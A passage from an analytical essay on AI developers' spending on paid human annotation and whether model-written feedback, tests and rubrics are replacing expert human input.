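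There are no good statistics on what developers spend in total on paid human input. Investors and industry insiders gave The Verge rough estimates of over $10 billion for 2025, most of it from about five companies. If those five accounted for 80%, they would have spent an average of $1.6 billion each. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu), a recruiting company's guide, gives a lower figure of about $1 billion a year for each major developer and credits it to a 2025 TIME investigation. The estimates are close enough to suggest the right order of magnitude, but they may rest on the same insiders' guesses.

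Vendors' valuations are weaker evidence than spending of how much language models need paid human input, because investors are betting on future sales. One Chinese vendor reached a valuation of $1 billion with only $30 million in orders, according to the headline of Osawa's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*.

Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion in June 2025 also doesn't show how much Meta valued the annotation. The deal roughly doubled Scale's valuation, but according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, Meta also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and members of his team, and got priority access to its data operations. *How Meta's Scale Deal Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) describes how rival developers moved work to other vendors. They evidently still wanted the data, but not from a company partly owned by a competitor. By September,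 Scale said it was working with Google and OpenAI, either again or still.

### What developers disclose

Most of these figures come from vendors, investors and journalists, because developers keep the details of their training private. But OpenAI reported how many contractors, demonstrations and rankings it used for InstructGPT, and Meta listed every weekly batch of comparisons for Llama 2. The later *DeepSeek-R1* paper distinguishes data that annotators wrote or checked from data that models produced.

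Daniel Kang, a computer scientist quoted in *Feeding the machine*, suspects that developers prefer to talk about data centres because spending on human data undermines what they tell investors. A company that promises a system able to learn any job would rather not publicise that it pays experts to teach the system individual jobs. Commercial secrecy may explain this preference equally well, since a list of data purchases would show competitors what a developer is working on.

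Developers also differ in how much data they buy. 虎嗅网 reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba increased their purchases in 2026, while Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rarely bought data. But a developer that buys little may still use a lot of human work that isn't counted in vendors' revenue. One of 虎嗅网's sources says that nine-tenths of DeepSeek's researchers work on data, and researchers in some companies label data themselves while they wait for computing time. According to Fast Company Middle East, OpenAI has reportedly hired more than 100 former bankers to help teach its models financial analysis.

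### Have models outgrown annotators?

The argument that current language models have outgrown paid human input rests on three premises: models can judge ordinary answers well enough to replace people, programs can judge answers that are definitely right or wrong, and models will master everything else without much new human data.

There is good evidence that models can judge ordinary answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with summaries and helpful conversation, training on AI feedback worked about as well as training on human feedback. The evidence is weaker for specialist work, where some model judges ranked medical answers quite differently from clinicians. A model judge may also have been trained on human feedback, so a developer that uses one instead of buying new comparisons may still depend on comparisons that someone paid for earlier.

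R1-Zero is strong evidence that programs can replace annotators for mathematics and programming problems. But someone still has to check that the tests are correct. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix bugs in real software, after finding substantive faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked.

The third premise is the least certain. A model that had truly learned mathematics and accounting should manage to fill in a tax return without special training on tax law and the latest tax software. If models generalised like this, Kang says, the need for human data would fall as they improved. Instead, developers are spending more than ever on data for increasingly specific tasks. Foody says that reinforcement learning has a "limited generalization radius", so developers need new tests for everything they want a model to do well. His company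 sells those tests, but its customers' spending suggests they at least partly agree with him.

However, the amount developers spend on data doesn't prove that they need it. A developer may buy data because its rivals do, or because a few hundred million dollars seems a reasonable price for a small chance of getting ahead. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that Chinese developers have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy, and have blacklisted vendors whose data was a mess.

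Total spending can also rise while the need for paid input in each field falls. When a vendor has supplied data on one branch of law, the next order is for another branch. The linguistics expert who struggled to find tasks that GPT-5 would fail may soon have little left to contribute in that field, even if OpenAI spends more on finance data that year. Rising spending may therefore mean that developers are moving through many fields, not that models have failed to learn the earlier ones.

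Demand for a particular kind of annotation work can collapse too. Appen, an older annotation company that depended on five clients for 80% of its revenue, lost 97% of its market value between August 2020 and late 2025. Competition may explain part of this, but Appen's decline shows that industry growth doesn't protect every vendor or annotator.

The argument is therefore convincing for everyday comparisons and for problems with reliable automatic checks. For professional work, it depends on a kind of generalisation that developers don't seem to have achieved yet, judging by the human input they buy.

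### Has the work only moved?

The opposing argument is that people still have to set the standards that a program or model applies, so automatic rewards have only moved human labour from people who judge answers to people who write the criteria and tests.

The rubric orders support the claim that the work has moved, and the estimate of a million hours suggests that the new work can be larger than the old. But different people are doing it, because a worker who drew boxes around cars can't simply switch to writing rubrics for cancer treatment. The startup Mechanize, which sells training environments, argued in a 2025 essay that highly skilled specialists would replace low-paid annotators.

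Perrigo (2025), in *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, agrees that the big money has moved to experts but doubts that low-paid work is disappearing. Milagros Miceli, who studies data workers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told him their numbers did not seem to be falling. Many who used to label data or moderate content now check whether AI models are working as planned. Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, says developers still buy the older kinds of data alongside the new ones. Neither gives figures, and Chen has an interest in the answer. If they are right, expert work has added to the older work more than it has replaced it.

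The most serious problem for this argument is that models can also write criteria and tests. DeepSeek used a model to generate tests for programming problems. Gunjal and colleagues' experiment on health questions gives some idea of how much experts add to rubrics. Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers produced about three-quarters of the improvement that physicians' rubrics did over using a model's overall rating as the reward.

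Those results come from a small model tested against criteria that physicians had written. The remaining quarter could matter more than its size suggests if it includes rare but dangerous mistakes. In the Skywork experiments, people working with a model did much better on subjective questions than a model alone, but people had also set the standard for that test.

Each hour of paid human work may also shape far more of a model's training than it used to, even if developers buy as many hours as before. An annotator's comparison covers only two answers, while a criterion for judging answers can apply to any number of them.

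None of these experiments shows how much worse a leading 2026 model would be without paid human input. The comparison between R1-Zero and the final DeepSeek-R1 comes closer, because both started from the same large base model. The final version was much better at following instructions, but its extra training combined annotators' work with far more model-generated data, so the improvement can't be credited to annotators alone.

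A better test would train three copies of the same model, one with rubrics written by experts, one with rubrics written by a model and one with no rubrics, and have other experts judge their work on real tasks. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese developers have started running ablations on the data they buy, leaving out part of the training data to measure its effect, but it gives no results.
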